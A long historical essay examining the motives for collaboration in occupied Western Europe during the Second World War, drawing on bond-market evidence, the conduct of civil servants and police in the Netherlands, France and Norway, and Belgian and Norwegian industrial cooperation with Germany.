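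By the end of 1940, prefects and German officials in the occupied zone of France were reporting that most people hoped for a British victory. Lackerstein (2005), in *National Regeneration in Vichy France*, writes that support for the regime, which had always been mainly support for Pétain himself, fell rapidly from 1941 as shortages began to hurt. In August 1941 Pétain complained on the radio of an "ill wind" rising in several regions. German armies were advancing quickly through Russia that month, so the public was turning against collaboration while Germany still seemed to be winning.

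This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it. The reports are better evidence of what people hoped for than of what they expected, and someone may hope for a British victory while planning for a German one. Also, disliking Vichy was much less dangerous than acting against it.

### What bond prices add

In *Using financial markets to analyze history*, Frey and Waldenström argue that written sources are often biased and that market prices can supplement them. Governments had sold bonds abroad before the war, and investors in neutral countries kept trading them during it. Investors who misjudged the war lost money, so even those who admired Hitler had reason to judge his chances of winning objectively.

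Suppose investors think a German bond will be worth 60 francs if Germany wins and 10 if it loses. If they consider the two outcomes equally likely, and ignore interest and risk, they will pay about 35 francs. If the price drops to 25, the implied chance of a German victory has fallen to 30 per cent. But the price also depends on what investors think the bond will be worth in each case. If they decide that a defeated Germany would pay nothing, the price falls from 35 to 30 without any change in the odds of victory.

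Frey and Kucher (2000), in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, studied monthly prices of government bonds in Switzerland, where the government did not intervene in the bond market except to close it in May and June 1940. They first looked for statistically significant sudden changes in prices and then asked what had happened at the time. The largest change for German bonds came at the outbreak of war in 1939, when they fell 39 per cent, while French bonds fell 25 per cent and Belgian bonds 10 per cent. The table gives the later changes, from the invasion of the West in May 1940 to February 1945. The 1940 figures compare prices before and after the closure, and all the others, including those for 1939, are changes relative to the other government bonds on the market.

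| Date | German bonds | French bonds | Belgian bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 1940 | Market closed | −31% | −35% |
| December 1941 | −5% | No jump | No jump |
| November 1942 | −7% | No jump | No jump |
| February 1943 | No jump | No jump | +10% |
| June 1944 | No jump | +16% | +6% |
| February 1945 | −34% | No jump | No jump |

Prices also drifted between these jumps. After the victories of 1940, German bonds recovered to their pre-war level but did not rise above it, from which Frey and Kucher infer that investors expected peace and a return to normal. German bonds began a lasting decline in the second half of 1941. French and Belgian bonds rose for most of the occupation, and French bonds never lost all their value, even after France stopped paying interest in November 1942. Some investors evidently believed throughout the occupation that France would regain its independence.

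Frey and Kucher attribute the November 1942 drop to the Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad, but with monthly prices they cannot really separate its effect from that of the Allied landings in North Africa earlier that month.

Stockholm prices are weekly and so more precise. An essay by Waldenström and Frey in *Essays in Historical Finance* (Waldenström, 2003) finds that German bonds in Stockholm more than tripled in price between December 1939 and September 1940, then lost about 60 per cent by early 1944. Norwegian bonds jumped 35 per cent around the end of January 1943, as the German army at Stalingrad was surrendering. *How Government Bond Prices Reflect Wartime Events* (Waldenström and Frey, 2002) concludes that the battle really was a turning point.

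But Danish bonds did not jump at Stalingrad. They had fallen 42 per cent when Germany invaded and then nearly doubled by February 1941, when Germany looked close to winning the war. Investors had noticed that the occupation was mild and that Denmark still ran its own affairs. An occupied country's bonds can therefore rise without investors expecting its liberation.

These investors were also not the people deciding whether to collaborate. Nearly all those in Stockholm were Swedes, and nobody knows who was trading in Switzerland. Prices inside occupied countries would be better evidence, but governments interfered with them. Waldenström calculates that price controls in Copenhagen kept the yield on Danish bonds there about five percentage points below their yield in Stockholm, which made the bonds look much safer than investors in Stockholm thought they were.

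Oosterlinck (2003), in *The bond market and the legitimacy of Vichy France*, avoids part of this problem by comparing two French bonds. Any post-war French government would probably honour the old 3 per cent *rentes*, but it might refuse to repay money that Vichy had borrowed. The gap between the two bonds therefore reflects how likely French investors thought it was that Vichy's debts would be repaid after Vichy fell, and it is unaffected by anything that moved both bonds equally. Oosterlinck finds that the gap responded more to political events than to military ones. These investors cared about which Frenchmen would govern after the war, as well as whether Germany would lose.

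Together, the prices suggest that well-informed outsiders began to doubt Germany in 1941, well before Stalingrad. When Laval gave his speech, German bonds had been falling in Switzerland for about a year. He may not have shared Swiss investors' doubts, but anyone who looked could have seen them.

### Who changed sides

Darlan fits the theory best. In the summer of 1941, a few months after offering Germany bases, he told the American ambassador that he would welcome the Americans if they landed at Marseille with half a million men and several thousand tanks and aircraft. He happened to be in Algiers, visiting his sick son, when the Americans landed there in November 1942. Within days he had ordered French forces to stop fighting and taken charge of French North Africa under American protection, where he remained in power until a young royalist shot him on Christmas Eve.

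Other Vichy men followed. Marcel Peyrouton, the interior minister who had signed the first Jewish statute, became governor of Algeria in January 1943. In mainland France the Resistance set up a network to recruit civil servants, who could stay in their jobs while passing on information and deliberately losing files. Some of them had opposed the Germans all along and only now had an organisation to join, while others wanted protection in case Germany lost. The two groups are hard to tell apart, because those who joined for protection had good reason to claim later that they had been patriots from the start.

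But some people worked for both sides out of conviction rather than as insurance. *A Perilous History* (Douzou, 2019) discusses Johanna Barasz's research on resisters who also admired Pétain and supported his policies. They included Henri Frenay, who founded one of the largest resistance movements, and the future president François Mitterrand. Barasz thinks many of these people were ambivalent rather than duplicitous, sincerely believing that France must both resist Germany and support Pétain. They could not hold both positions indefinitely, and eventually had to give up on Vichy. Frenay began organising when Germany was at its strongest, which a sensible opportunist would not have done.

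Most people committed to neither side. The French called this *attentisme*, or wait-and-see, and used the word as an insult. Collaborationists in Paris accused Vichy of it, and by 1943 communists were accusing other resisters who wanted to save their weapons for the Allied landings. But waiting made good sense while the outcome was uncertain, because an ordinary shopkeeper had little to gain by picking the winner early and could lose everything by picking the loser.

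When it became clear who would win, people quickly joined the winning side. By common estimates, the French resistance forces grew from about 100,000 in June 1944 to some 400,000 by October, and veterans joked that the uniforms of officers who joined late smelled of mothballs. Parisians cheered Pétain when he visited the city in April and de Gaulle when he arrived in August. The two crowds may have been different people, and Pétain had come to mourn the victims of Allied bombing, so the cheers don't necessarily show the fickleness they are often said to show.

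The Dutch and Norwegian Nazi parties, by contrast, still gained members at times after Stalingrad. Expectations about who would win seem to have shaped what officials and bystanders did much more than what people who had joined a cause did.

### Forced labour and the communists

Resistance in France grew strongly in 1943, as the theory would predict, but forced labour may also explain the growth. Laval's appeal for volunteers had produced too few workers, so in September 1942 Vichy gave itself the power to conscript them. On 16 February 1943, two weeks after the surrender at Stalingrad, it ordered young men born between 1920 and 1922 to do two years of compulsory work service, which most would do in Germany. Perhaps 200,000 men or more went into hiding. Most stayed on farms or with relatives, but a minority joined the armed bands in the hills known as the maquis, which had hardly existed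 before.

The two events came so close together that we cannot tell from the rise in numbers which mattered more. Luxembourg is a better test, because Germany announced that it would conscript young Luxembourgers into its army at the end of August 1942, when German troops were approaching Stalingrad and still seemed likely to take it. Workers went on strike across the country, and the Germans executed 21 people. Conscription could therefore provoke resistance even without bad news from the front.

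In France the two causes probably reinforced each other. A young man might try hiding in a barn if he expected the Allies within months, but he could hardly plan to stay there through another ten years of war. A farmer who also expected the Allies soon would be more willing to feed him.

The communists are a harder case for the theory. After the Nazi–Soviet pact of August 1939, their party condemned the war as a fight between imperialists, and in the summer of 1940 its representatives in Paris asked the Germans for permission to publish the party newspaper legally. Douzou writes that between 1939 and 1941 the party apparatus linked to Moscow was not committed to outright resistance. Some communists resisted anyway, and some helped lead a huge miners' strike in northern France in May and June 1941.

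The French Communist Party committed itself fully to resistance only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. In August a communist shot dead a German naval cadet in the Paris metro, and a campaign of attacks followed. By that autumn the German army was close to Moscow. The communists had been most accommodating to Germany when it was fighting Britain, and they took up arms when it seemed about to destroy the Soviet Union, so loyalty to the Soviet Union, rather than the odds of a German victory, explains their choices.

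### Staying with the losing side

Vichy founded the Milice, a paramilitary force for fighting the Resistance, on 30 January 1943, three days before the last German troops at Stalingrad surrendered. It reached perhaps 30,000 members, about half of them active. Its members informed on neighbours, hunted the maquis alongside the Germans, and tortured and murdered people. If people had collaborated only because they expected Germany to win, almost nobody would have joined.

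Some members of the Milice were fierce anti-communists, and Soviet victories made them more afraid of communism without weakening their commitment to fighting it. Forced labour drove some young men into the maquis, but it also helped the Milice recruit men to hunt the maquis, because its members did not have to go to Germany. Full-time members also drew a wage. A recruit who joined for the exemption or the wage needed Vichy to last a year or two, but he did not have to believe that Germany would win the war.

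Joseph Darnand, who ran the Milice, had been a hero of both wars against Germany. According to several accounts, he tentatively approached the Free French in the summer of 1943, without success. That August he took an oath to Hitler as an officer in the Waffen-SS. By then the Resistance had begun killing his men, the Milice was taking revenge, and each killing gave both sides more reason to fight on. After resisters shot Vichy's propaganda minister, Philippe Henriot, in June 1944, members of the Milice murdered the former minister Georges Mandel.

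A collaborator who expected Germany to lose could still have had reason to stay. Suppose a member of the Milice in 1944 gives Germany one chance in ten of winning. If the Resistance will shoot him whether or not he deserts, deserting gains him nothing, while staying gives him a one-in-ten chance of ending up on the winning side. His choice depends less on which side he expects to win than on whether that side would accept him. An official who had only stamped papers could leave with little risk, but someone who had denounced or killed people could not. As those who could leave safely did so, the people who remained were increasingly those who had done the most harm.

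As Vichy's interior minister, Pierre Pucheu was involved in choosing communist hostages for the Germans to shoot. He later decided that Germany would lose, and in 1943 he went to North Africa to fight for the Allies. The French authorities there arrested him and executed him by firing squad in March 1944, which gave the men still at Vichy little reason to switch sides as he had.

On 6 August 1944, with American troops advancing through western France, Pétain finally wrote to Laval to condemn the crimes of the Milice. Darnand answered that Pétain had been congratulating him for four years and had begun to object only now that the Americans were nearing Paris. Two weeks later, Darnand was withdrawing to Germany with several thousand of his men and their families.

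## Civil servants and police who carried on working

Most of the people who helped Germany were registrars, tax inspectors and policemen who already had their jobs when the Germans arrived and kept doing them. They never faced a choice as stark as Darnand's. On this view of collaboration, they helped Germany more than believers or opportunists did, because Germany needed ordinary administration most.

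### How few Germans there were

The military historian Rowland White counts 89 Germans administering all of Denmark, a figure that Charlton (2025) repeats in *"Soft" Totalitarianism in the Third Reich*. Denmark had nearly four million people, so there was one German administrator for every 43,000. In the Netherlands, Reich Commissar Arthur Seyss-Inquart had 1,596 officials in 1941, or about one for every 5,600 people.

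The number of Germans administering occupied France depends heavily on whom one counts. Seibel (2010), in *Machtteilende Besatzungsverwaltung und Judenverfolgung*, puts the staff of the military headquarters in Paris at about 1,100. In March 1942 the German military administration had some 22,000 people across occupied France, most of them ordinary soldiers. One estimate for everyone working for German agencies, excluding the occupation troops, is 80,000. The lowest of these figures gives one German for every 36,000 French people, and the highest gives one for every 500. The smallest figures cover only the supervisors, who could also call on an army. Still, even 80,000 people could not have run a country of forty million without French officials.

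Relying on local officials did more than save manpower. Seibel argues that ruling the West by force alone would have brought more unrest and a smaller yield. The German supervisors also needed local officials to tell them what was going on, so they had a reason to stay on good terms with those officials.

Dutch ministry officials and their German supervisors often got on very well. NL Times' *Dutch officials cooperated closely with German occupiers during WWII* (2023) reports on a doctoral thesis by the historian Gert Jan van Setten, who found that each ministry had several dozen German supervisors. Dutch officials could do nothing without a supervisor's initials, but most of these Germans were competent professionals who respected Dutch expertise. They also wanted to keep their comfortable postings, especially once bombs were falling on Germany. Together the two groups kept pushy and incompetent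 NSB members out of the ministries.

### The Dutch civil service, step by step

In 1937 the Dutch government drew up confidential instructions in case of occupation, the *Aanwijzingen*. *Initial Choices and Conditions*, a chapter on how the Netherlands and France responded to defeat, quotes them in translation. The head of state and the cabinet would go abroad. The civil service, led by the secretaries-general, would stay and keep the administration working as well as possible "in the interests of the population". This implied that officials should leave once their work was doing the population more harm than good, but they had to judge for themselves when that point had come.

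The plan relied on the Hague Regulations, whose drafters assumed that an occupying army's needs could be kept separate from civilian life. That was already doubtful in 1907. By 1940, a well-run railway or labour exchange helped the German war effort whatever its manager intended.

In May 1940 the secretaries-general said they would cooperate loyally as long as German orders did not plainly go against Dutch interests and Germany did not install a Nazi government. A German official reported that their only worry was the "Jewish question", and that they wanted Germany to treat the Hague Regulations as binding. They warned that they would walk out of the ceremony at which Seyss-Inquart took office if he criticised the queen. They attended the ceremony but stayed away from the meal. Seyss-Inquart told his audience that Germany had not come to impose its political convictions.

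Later that summer, the Germans told the ministries to stop appointing or promoting Jews. The secretaries-general objected and then passed the order on. In October, more than 200,000 public employees throughout the country, including schoolteachers, received a form on which to declare whether they were of "Aryan" descent. Nearly all filled it in. Those without Jewish grandparents could sign it in a minute and without lying. The judges of the Supreme Court voted twelve to five to sign.

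In November, on German orders, the ministries used the forms to suspend about 2,500 Jewish employees, including Lodewijk Visser, the president of the Supreme Court. They were still paid at first, so their colleagues could tell themselves that the measure was temporary. The suspended employees were dismissed within months.

In January 1941 Seyss-Inquart ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with the local authorities. About 160,000 people registered, each paying a guilder. The clerks who took their forms had been registering births and changes of address for years. In Amsterdam, city officials then prepared a map for the Germans with one dot for every ten Jewish residents.

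Jacob Lentz, head of the national inspectorate of population registers, made this information so useful. Before the war he had given the Netherlands one of the best registration systems in Europe, with a card for every resident. He had also designed an identity card, but the government rejected it in early 1940 because it seemed to treat every citizen as a potential criminal. Under the occupation, adults had to carry Lentz's card from 1941. It had a photograph, a fingerprint and a watermark, and German police experts thought it better than their own. His office in The Hague kept a matching record for each card, so a forgery that fooled a policeman in the street could still be detected there. Later in 1941 Jews had to have a large J stamped on their cards.

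Lentz was not a member of the NSB, and hatred of Jews does not seem to have driven him. He cared about complete and accurate registers, and the occupation removed the politicians who had stood in his way. After the war a Dutch court sentenced him to three years in prison.

When the deportations began in July 1942, the Germans had names, addresses and a reliable way to check identities. They first sent letters ordering Jews to report for work in Germany. As fewer people obeyed, the Amsterdam police began fetching them from their homes in the evenings. In September Rauter told Himmler that the Dutch police were doing splendidly and were arresting Jews by the hundred, day and night. Willy Lages, who ran the German security police in Amsterdam, said after the war that without Dutch policemen his men could hardly have caught a tenth of the Jews. Lages had good reason to spread the blame, but he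 did have few men of his own.

The early measures in France and Belgium were also paperwork. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* describes how the German authorities excluded Jews gradually, through dismissals and registration, and so made the local civil services accomplices. An official who had handled the declaration of descent in October would find it awkward to object to registration on grounds of conscience, because he would then have to question his own earlier work. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum similarly notes that people need to bring their beliefs into line with their conduct, and suggests that they usually find a justification quickly.

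The museum also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which up to two-thirds of volunteers gave what they thought were the strongest electric shocks when a man posing as a scientist told them to. The psychologists Steve Reicher and Alex Haslam later argued that such people obey because they share the authority's goals. Sharing a small part of those goals may be enough. Lentz, for example, wanted a perfect register, as the Germans did.

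### French officials

France had made no plan like the Dutch one because its leaders had not expected to lose, but its senior officials still adapted quickly. *In Defeated France* (Franck, 1942), an article for American readers, traces this to the 1930s, when governments kept falling and increasingly ruled by decree. The experts who wrote the decrees stayed in office through these changes and came to despise the politicians. After the armistice, Franck writes, these experts "began immediately to rule once more in their own little fields" without stopping to discuss whether the new order was good or bad.

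Franck was writing a wartime polemic and had no access to ministry files. He also says that these men liked jobs and power above everything, so habit was not their only motive. But habit helps explain why many of them did not experience June 1940 as a moment of decision. They had never felt responsible for the politics of the governments they served.

In *Collaboreren op niveau*, the sociologist Lammers offers two explanations for why people who did not share the occupier's ideology cooperated in this way. They may have been pursuing their own interests and those of the people they represented, or their institutions may have tended to keep themselves going under a stronger foreign power. The second explanation fits the French police particularly well.

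### The police in Paris and Oslo

In July 1942, Bousquet asked Oberg for autonomy for the French police, and he got much of it. According to Seibel, Oberg largely gave up issuing direct orders to the French police under an agreement the two men reached in August. By then, the police had already shown Oberg how useful they could be to him.

The round-up in Paris began before dawn on 16 July. Estimates of the number of French police involved range from about 4,500 to 9,000. They worked from more than 27,000 index cards from a census of Jews that the Paris police had carried out on German orders in 1940. Their written instructions were to discuss nothing with the people they were arresting, to make sure that the gas, electricity and water were off, and to leave any pets with the concierge.

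French police arrested 13,152 people over the two main days and their aftermath, according to Fandom's *German military administration in occupied France during World War II*. They held families with children in a cycling stadium, the Vélodrome d'Hiver, which gave the round-up its name. Nearly all the victims later died at Auschwitz.

More than half of the people named on the cards escaped arrest. Rumours had been going round for days, some started by policemen, and Jewish organisations had handed out leaflets. Some officers gave a family an hour to pack and did not hurry back, while others broke down doors. This variation suggests that the police had some freedom, but it also shows that a large force could do enormous damage even when many of its men were half-hearted. In August 1944, with the Americans approaching, the same police went on strike and then fought the Germans for control of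 police headquarters.

In Norway the police had fewer people to find. On 26 October 1942 they began arresting Jewish men across the country, while most of the women had to report to a police station every day. One month later they went to arrest the women and children in Oslo. Knut Rød, a police inspector who belonged to Quisling's party, organised the operation with about 300 men and 100 hired taxis. His men included ordinary Oslo policemen as well as members of the party's organisations and the new political police. That afternoon the German ship *Donau* left with 532 Jews on board, nine of whom survived the war.

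The round-ups of Jews in Oslo and Paris were much the same, even though Oslo's police served a government led by Quisling and the commanders in Paris thought of themselves as servants of the French state. In both cities, local men with lists went to addresses that local offices had recorded, and the Germans mostly stayed out of sight. Some Jews in Norway escaped to Sweden thanks to warnings from policemen.

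Norwegian courts tried Rød twice after the war and acquitted him both times, the second time in 1948. The judges accepted that he had secretly helped the resistance, and thought he would have lost the position that made this possible if he had refused to organise the arrests. He went back to work in the police and retired in 1965.

### Staying to prevent worse

Rød's acquittal rests on the defence that officials all over Western Europe used after the war. They argued that if they had resigned, a Nazi would have taken their place and everyone would have been worse off. The Dutch still call someone in this position a *burgemeester in oorlogstijd*, a "mayor in wartime".

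The prediction about successors was often correct. When the Dutch secretaries-general for justice and finance left in early 1941, the Germans replaced them with two members of the NSB, Jaap Schrieke and Meinoud Rost van Tonningen. Joods Monument's *Civil administration* notes that the Germans otherwise replaced only a few senior officials with Nazi sympathisers, so those who stayed kept many posts out of Nazi hands. Van Setten also found that much of what the officials did was useful. In 1951, 399 measures from the occupation were still in force in the Netherlands, and several improved pensions, health insurance or the protection of tenants. But he thinks this sensible everyday work made a criminal regime look more or less reasonable. He did not examine the civil service's part in persecuting Jews.

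Staying also saved some lives directly. Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general for the interior, kept his post until September 1944. He and a colleague persuaded the Germans to exempt nearly 700 Jews, most of them from prominent families, and almost all of them survived. But his ministry also included Lentz's inspectorate, whose records of Jews covered 160,000 people.

The political scientist Hollander supports the defence in more general terms, arguing that governments that cooperated loyally on military or economic matters could often get away with carrying out deportations only partly or without enthusiasm. Denmark fits this argument well. It is a weaker defence of the Dutch secretaries-general, because they did not use their cooperation to bargain over the Jews in general. Their main bargaining power was the threat to stop work, which became less believable each time they decided not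 to use it.

Philip Morgan's *Hitler's Collaborators* examines officials and businessmen in this position. According to Waxman's (2018) review, Morgan follows them from compromises that looked sensible, made to keep as much self-government as possible, to their acceptance of the deportations. He asks readers to imagine the choices as these people saw them, but he concludes that most people take the easiest course when there are few chances for meaningful opposition, not that these officials and businessmen were mostly preventing something worse. Waxman remarks that some readers might want Morgan to be a little less understanding and to condemn more.

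Another weakness in the defence is that a more malicious replacement would not necessarily have been more useful to the Germans, which is why they had left most experienced officials in place. An NSB zealot in Lentz's job would probably have produced a less effective identity card.

Belgium gives some idea of what happened when officials withheld their help. In October 1940 the Belgian secretaries-general refused to issue decrees against Jews, telling the Germans that the constitution did not allow it. The Germans issued the decrees themselves, and Belgian municipalities still registered Jews. In June 1942 the mayors of greater Brussels refused to hand out the yellow star. The German authorities had to distribute it themselves, and did not punish the mayors.

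Antwerp's city administration handed out the yellow stars that Jews had to wear, and in August 1942 its police helped with the round-ups, arresting more than 1,200 Jews in one night. Germany deported about two-thirds of Antwerp's Jews, compared with fewer than two-fifths of those in Brussels. Antwerp also had stronger antisemitic movements, and its Jews lived closer together, so police help cannot explain the whole difference, but it very likely explains some of it.

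### What happened to those who refused

In Western Europe, at least before 1943, officials who refused usually faced consequences milder than death. Those who would have been killed for refusing had much the same motive as the prisoners at Trawniki.

The judges of Norway's Supreme Court resigned together in December 1940, when Terboven claimed the power to override them. Quisling's supporters replaced them, as people who defended staying in office would have predicted, but the judges kept their freedom, and their resignation showed other Norwegians that the new courts were not independent. In Vichy France, Franck reports, the resignation of the foreign ministry's legal adviser, Jules Basdevant, caused a commotion. General Robert de Saint-Vincent, the military governor of Lyon, refused in August 1942 to provide troops to help load Jews onto a deportation train, and Vichy retired him within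 days.

Public protest was more dangerous than quietly leaving. In November 1940 Rudolph Cleveringa, dean of the law faculty at Leiden, spoke to a packed hall against the dismissal of a Jewish colleague. The Germans arrested him the next day and held him for about eight months. Even in Germany, according to the museum, the regime left Bishop Clemens von Galen unpunished when he denounced the killing of psychiatric patients in 1941, but executed the students of the White Rose group, who attacked the dictatorship as a whole. An official who declined one task was usually in a position more like the bishop's than the students'.

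Many officials preferred to refuse secretly. In Nancy, in July 1942, Édouard Vigneron and Pierre Marie of the police department for foreigners warned the Jews they were supposed to arrest. The police found only 32 of the 385 people on the list. Vigneron later spent some months in prison. René Carmille, who ran France's national statistics service, is often said to have sabotaged the punched-card files that could have identified Jews. The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weaker than is often claimed, but he certainly worked for the resistance, and he died at Dachau in 1945. These refusals worked because they were secret, but secrecy also makes such refusals hard to count, since nearly every official claimed one after the war.

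The penalties became much harsher as the war turned against Germany. In March 1943 Dutch military policemen at Grootegast, a village near Groningen, refused to arrest the last Jews in their district, and the Germans sent them to a concentration camp. That August a Norwegian police officer, Gunnar Eilifsen, backed his men when they refused to bring in young women who had not reported for compulsory labour. A special court condemned him under a decree Quisling issued only afterwards, and a firing squad shot him. The Germans then arrested hundreds of Norwegian policemen and sent more than 250 of them to the Stutthof camp. In September 1944 they dissolved the Danish police force, which they no longer trusted, and deported about 2,000 of its members.

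A policeman who obeyed in the autumn of 1943 therefore had some grounds for pleading fear. Fear is a weaker excuse for the summer and autumn of 1942, when the French, Dutch and Norwegian police made their largest round-ups. A policeman who refused then risked his salary and pension, and perhaps prison. Losing a job was serious in a hungry country where an unemployed man might be sent to work in Germany. The officials who had filled in forms in 1940 faced even less danger, but they could not know what the forms would be used for. By the time they could, refusing had become much more dangerous.

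## Business profit and personal advancement

The simplest explanation of why firms in occupied Europe worked for the Germans is that it was profitable. Factory owners needed customers, and the largest was usually Germany. Personal gain is also the simplest explanation of why people took a dismissed colleague's post or sold information about their neighbours. But it is hard to tell whether a business owner was motivated by gain, because one who wanted to get rich and one who only wanted to stay open would often have accepted the same German order.

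### What refusal had cost in the last war

During the German occupation in the First World War, most Belgian industrialists refused to work for Germany. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Germans sometimes offered high prices, and requisitioned the machines of owners who turned down military orders. Nefors writes in *Civilians and occupation* that from 1916 the Germans systematically closed and dismantled factories and deported about 60,000 workers to Germany. So in 1940 an owner who refused could expect his factory to stand idle and to lose his machines and workers. If he accepted and Germany then lost, he might face trial, because Article 115 of the Belgian penal code made it a crime to sell arms to an enemy or trade with an enemy for profit.

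The British blockade made refusal costlier still. Belgium normally exported about half its steel, much of it overseas, and those markets were gone.

Force was only one of the methods Germany used to obtain goods from occupied countries. Frøland, Ingulstad and Scherner (2016), in *Industrial Collaboration in Nazi-Occupied Europe*, distinguish plundering, or outright seizure, from "mustering", in which the Germans outbid local buyers with money taken from the occupied country. In "coopting", the Germans worked through local authorities and firms and left civilians enough to keep the economy running. Firms in Western Europe responded with anything from full cooperation to deliberate underproduction or refusal.

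### The Galopin doctrine

Alexandre Galopin was governor of the Société Générale, the holding company that dominated Belgian heavy industry. From the summer of 1940 he chaired an informal committee of bankers and industrialists. The committee had no legal power to make policy, and its authority came from the firms its members controlled. Gillingham (1974), in *The Baron de Launoit*, reports that the Germans called Galopin the uncrowned king of Belgium.

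The committee's policy, later known as the Galopin doctrine, was to produce for Germany within limits. Belgium would export about six billion francs' worth of goods a year to Germany, enough to pay for the food it needed to import. Firms were not supposed to make weapons or ammunition, expand their plants, start new product lines or work for Germany for the sake of profit. Galopin argued that without exports, Belgians would go hungry and the Germans would deport idle workers, as they had in 1916.

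The limits soon loosened. In June 1941 a committee study recommended roughly doubling the export target, although by then it was clear that Germany would not send food in return. The study also narrowed the definition of a weapon. The target had only ever covered part of the trade, because over half of what Belgian firms made for the Germans went to German agencies in Belgium and northern France and did not count as exports.

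That same month Galopin quarrelled with Baron Paul de Launoit, head of the second-largest Belgian industrial group, over an order for 940 tonnes of steel billets that could be made into 75-millimetre shells. A firm in Galopin's group had accepted the order. De Launoit had refused a similar one, saying it would feed a campaign of slander against his steel company, Ougrée-Marihaye. Galopin answered that the ban covered arms, ammunition and their parts in the strict sense, and that raw material could not be condemned in advance just because it might end up in them. But he admitted that in a total war every delivery helped the enemy, since it freed other material for weapons. According to Nefors, he felt he had to draw the line somewhere, and thought that making weapons would offend the workers' sense of honour.

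De Launoit persuaded the German military governor to cancel the order. The Germans then disguised the order by reissuing it through a firm just across the border, and Ougrée filled it.

The doctrine's two justifications proved weak. Belgium got almost no food from Germany and lived on what its own farms grew. The industrialists never got a binding promise that production would protect workers. Until late 1943 different German authorities controlled labour and production, so the officials who placed the orders could not have kept such a promise. Deportations and production rose together until the end of that year. Working for Germany may still have protected some people, since growing German demand for both goods and workers could explain why both rose. But Gillingham is right that the industrialists kept using the argument long after they had reason to doubt it.

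He offers them a better defence, which is that Belgian industry, by supplying so much, strengthened the military administration in Brussels against the SS and the Nazi Party, and may have spared the country a harsher regime like the one in the Netherlands. Hitler did not impose civilian rule on Belgium until July 1944, a few weeks before the Allies arrived.

### How much Belgium supplied, and what firms earned

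Belgian industry produced about 65 billion francs' worth of goods for German buyers, more than the Belgian state's budget over the same period. German orders took about a third of the output of manufacturing that used steel in 1941 and two-thirds in 1942. After the war, investigators traced shipments from fifteen steelworks. By their figures, about 44 per cent of the steel went to Germany, either directly or in finished goods that Germans had ordered in Belgium. That share excludes steel for the mines and railways, which also served Germany.

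Profits moved in the opposite direction. The table shows the value of deliveries alongside company earnings. The earnings figures, which Gillingham takes from the economist Fernand Baudhuin, are given here as a percentage of their 1939 level.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to German buyers (billion Reichsmarks) | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Earnings of listed metal firms | 53% | 18% | Loss |
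| Earnings of listed coal firms | 103% | 39% | 4% |
| Earnings of listed chemical firms | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Total profits of all profitable companies | 70% | 63% | 55% |

Prices rose steeply in these years, so the real decline was even greater. If quick profit had been the main motive, the metal firms should have lost interest in German orders by 1942. However, the figures come from published accounts, and firms had good reason to look poor. Ougrée reported a loss of 186 million francs for the occupation. Adding back depreciation and its voluntary spending on workers' welfare turns the loss into a surplus of 134 million, or 6.3 per cent of turnover. Gillingham suspects that Ougrée kept at least two sets of books.

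He thinks the industrialists mainly wanted to keep what they had. A long shutdown might have left their firms unable to compete after the war, while open support for Germany could have led to the loss of their property if the Allies won. Producing without endorsing the Nazi cause was the safest course whoever won. The owners also gave money to the other side in case Germany lost, with de Launoit's company giving about 147 million francs to people in the resistance. The extreme collaborationists did not regard Galopin as one of their own, and Flemish members of the SS murdered him in February 1944.

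Other historians judge the committee less harshly. In a survey of the research, Luyten (2019) notes that Etienne Verhoeyen credited Gillingham with opening up the subject but thought he had drawn hasty conclusions from limited evidence. Verhoeyen later described the committee's policy as a choice of the lesser evil. Mark Van den Wijngaert, who used Galopin's own papers, preferred to call it accommodation, although much of that material came from a defence that the committee's heirs had prepared for the prosecutor. Nefors adds that shortages of coal and iron ore limited Belgian steel output as much as any change in the owners' attitude did. Luyten also points out that nobody has systematically studied what Belgian firms earned under the occupation, though the records of a post-war tax on war profits would make such a study possible.

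### Firms that went looking for orders

Some Belgian producers actively sought German business. The wire makers complained that they had too little steel, and in October 1942 they announced that they had taken on a large volume of German orders. Monthly wire production rose from 8,000 or 9,000 tonnes to 20,000 by December. Ougrée's share included hard wire for anti-submarine nets and soft wire for barbed wire. Its main wire works earned about 8.5 million francs a year from mid-1941 to May 1944, up from 5.5 million before the invasion, but clothing prices had more than tripled in the meantime.

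The Belgian cement industry had lost its export markets, and civilian building had almost stopped, so its cartel sought German business. By German estimates, 70 per cent of Belgian cement went into German military construction up to the end of 1942, and nearly all of it after that.

The same industrialists could be reluctant to make a product that might get them prosecuted. Toluene, a raw material for TNT, was plainly a munition. When the Germans demanded it in October 1941, the producers refused until the Belgian secretary-general for justice gave them legal cover, and even then they seem to have held back production. Ougrée's coke output fell to 61 per cent of its pre-war level, but its output of toluene, a by-product of coke production, fell to 13 per cent. Firms evidently had some control over how much they delivered, and used it when the risk of prosecution outweighed the profit.

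De Launoit himself had looked for German partners. In the summer of 1940 he signed an agreement with Otto Wolff, Germany's largest steel merchant, to sell Ougrée's products in Germany and south-eastern Europe. He also talked of a canal from Liège to Cologne. A Dresdner Bank representative praised him as an exception among Belgian businessmen, who usually received Germans coldly. The agreement came to nothing, because official cartels were soon distributing the orders. About 42 per cent of Ougrée's steel went to Germany, slightly less than the average for the fifteen works. De Launoit's early enthusiasm reflected his ambitions, but it made little difference to how much his company supplied.

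The doctrine carried little weight in textiles and building. Luyten finds that these firms were generally more willing to work for Germany, in textiles partly for political reasons. Flemish nationalists, some of them from the VNV, ran the new textile bodies and hoped to break the economic dominance of French-speaking Brussels. The Germans could also put more pressure on textile firms because they were shorter of raw materials and had no powerful holding companies behind them.

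### Norwegian aluminium and French vehicles

Germany needed aluminium for aircraft, and Norway had cheap hydroelectric power to make it with. The Germans planned to raise Norwegian output from 37,000 tonnes a year to 240,000 by 1944, according to the regional museum service Vestfoldmuseene. By May 1940, while Norwegian troops were still fighting, the aluminium company NACO and the fertiliser producer Norsk Hydro supported building a new plant. In Science Norway's *Norwegian industry complied with German war efforts* (2013), the historian Hans Otto Frøland says that neither company had Nazis in its management. NACO wanted to defend its position, and Hydro wanted to break into aluminium. Frøland adds that many firms had to choose between bankruptcy and cooperation.

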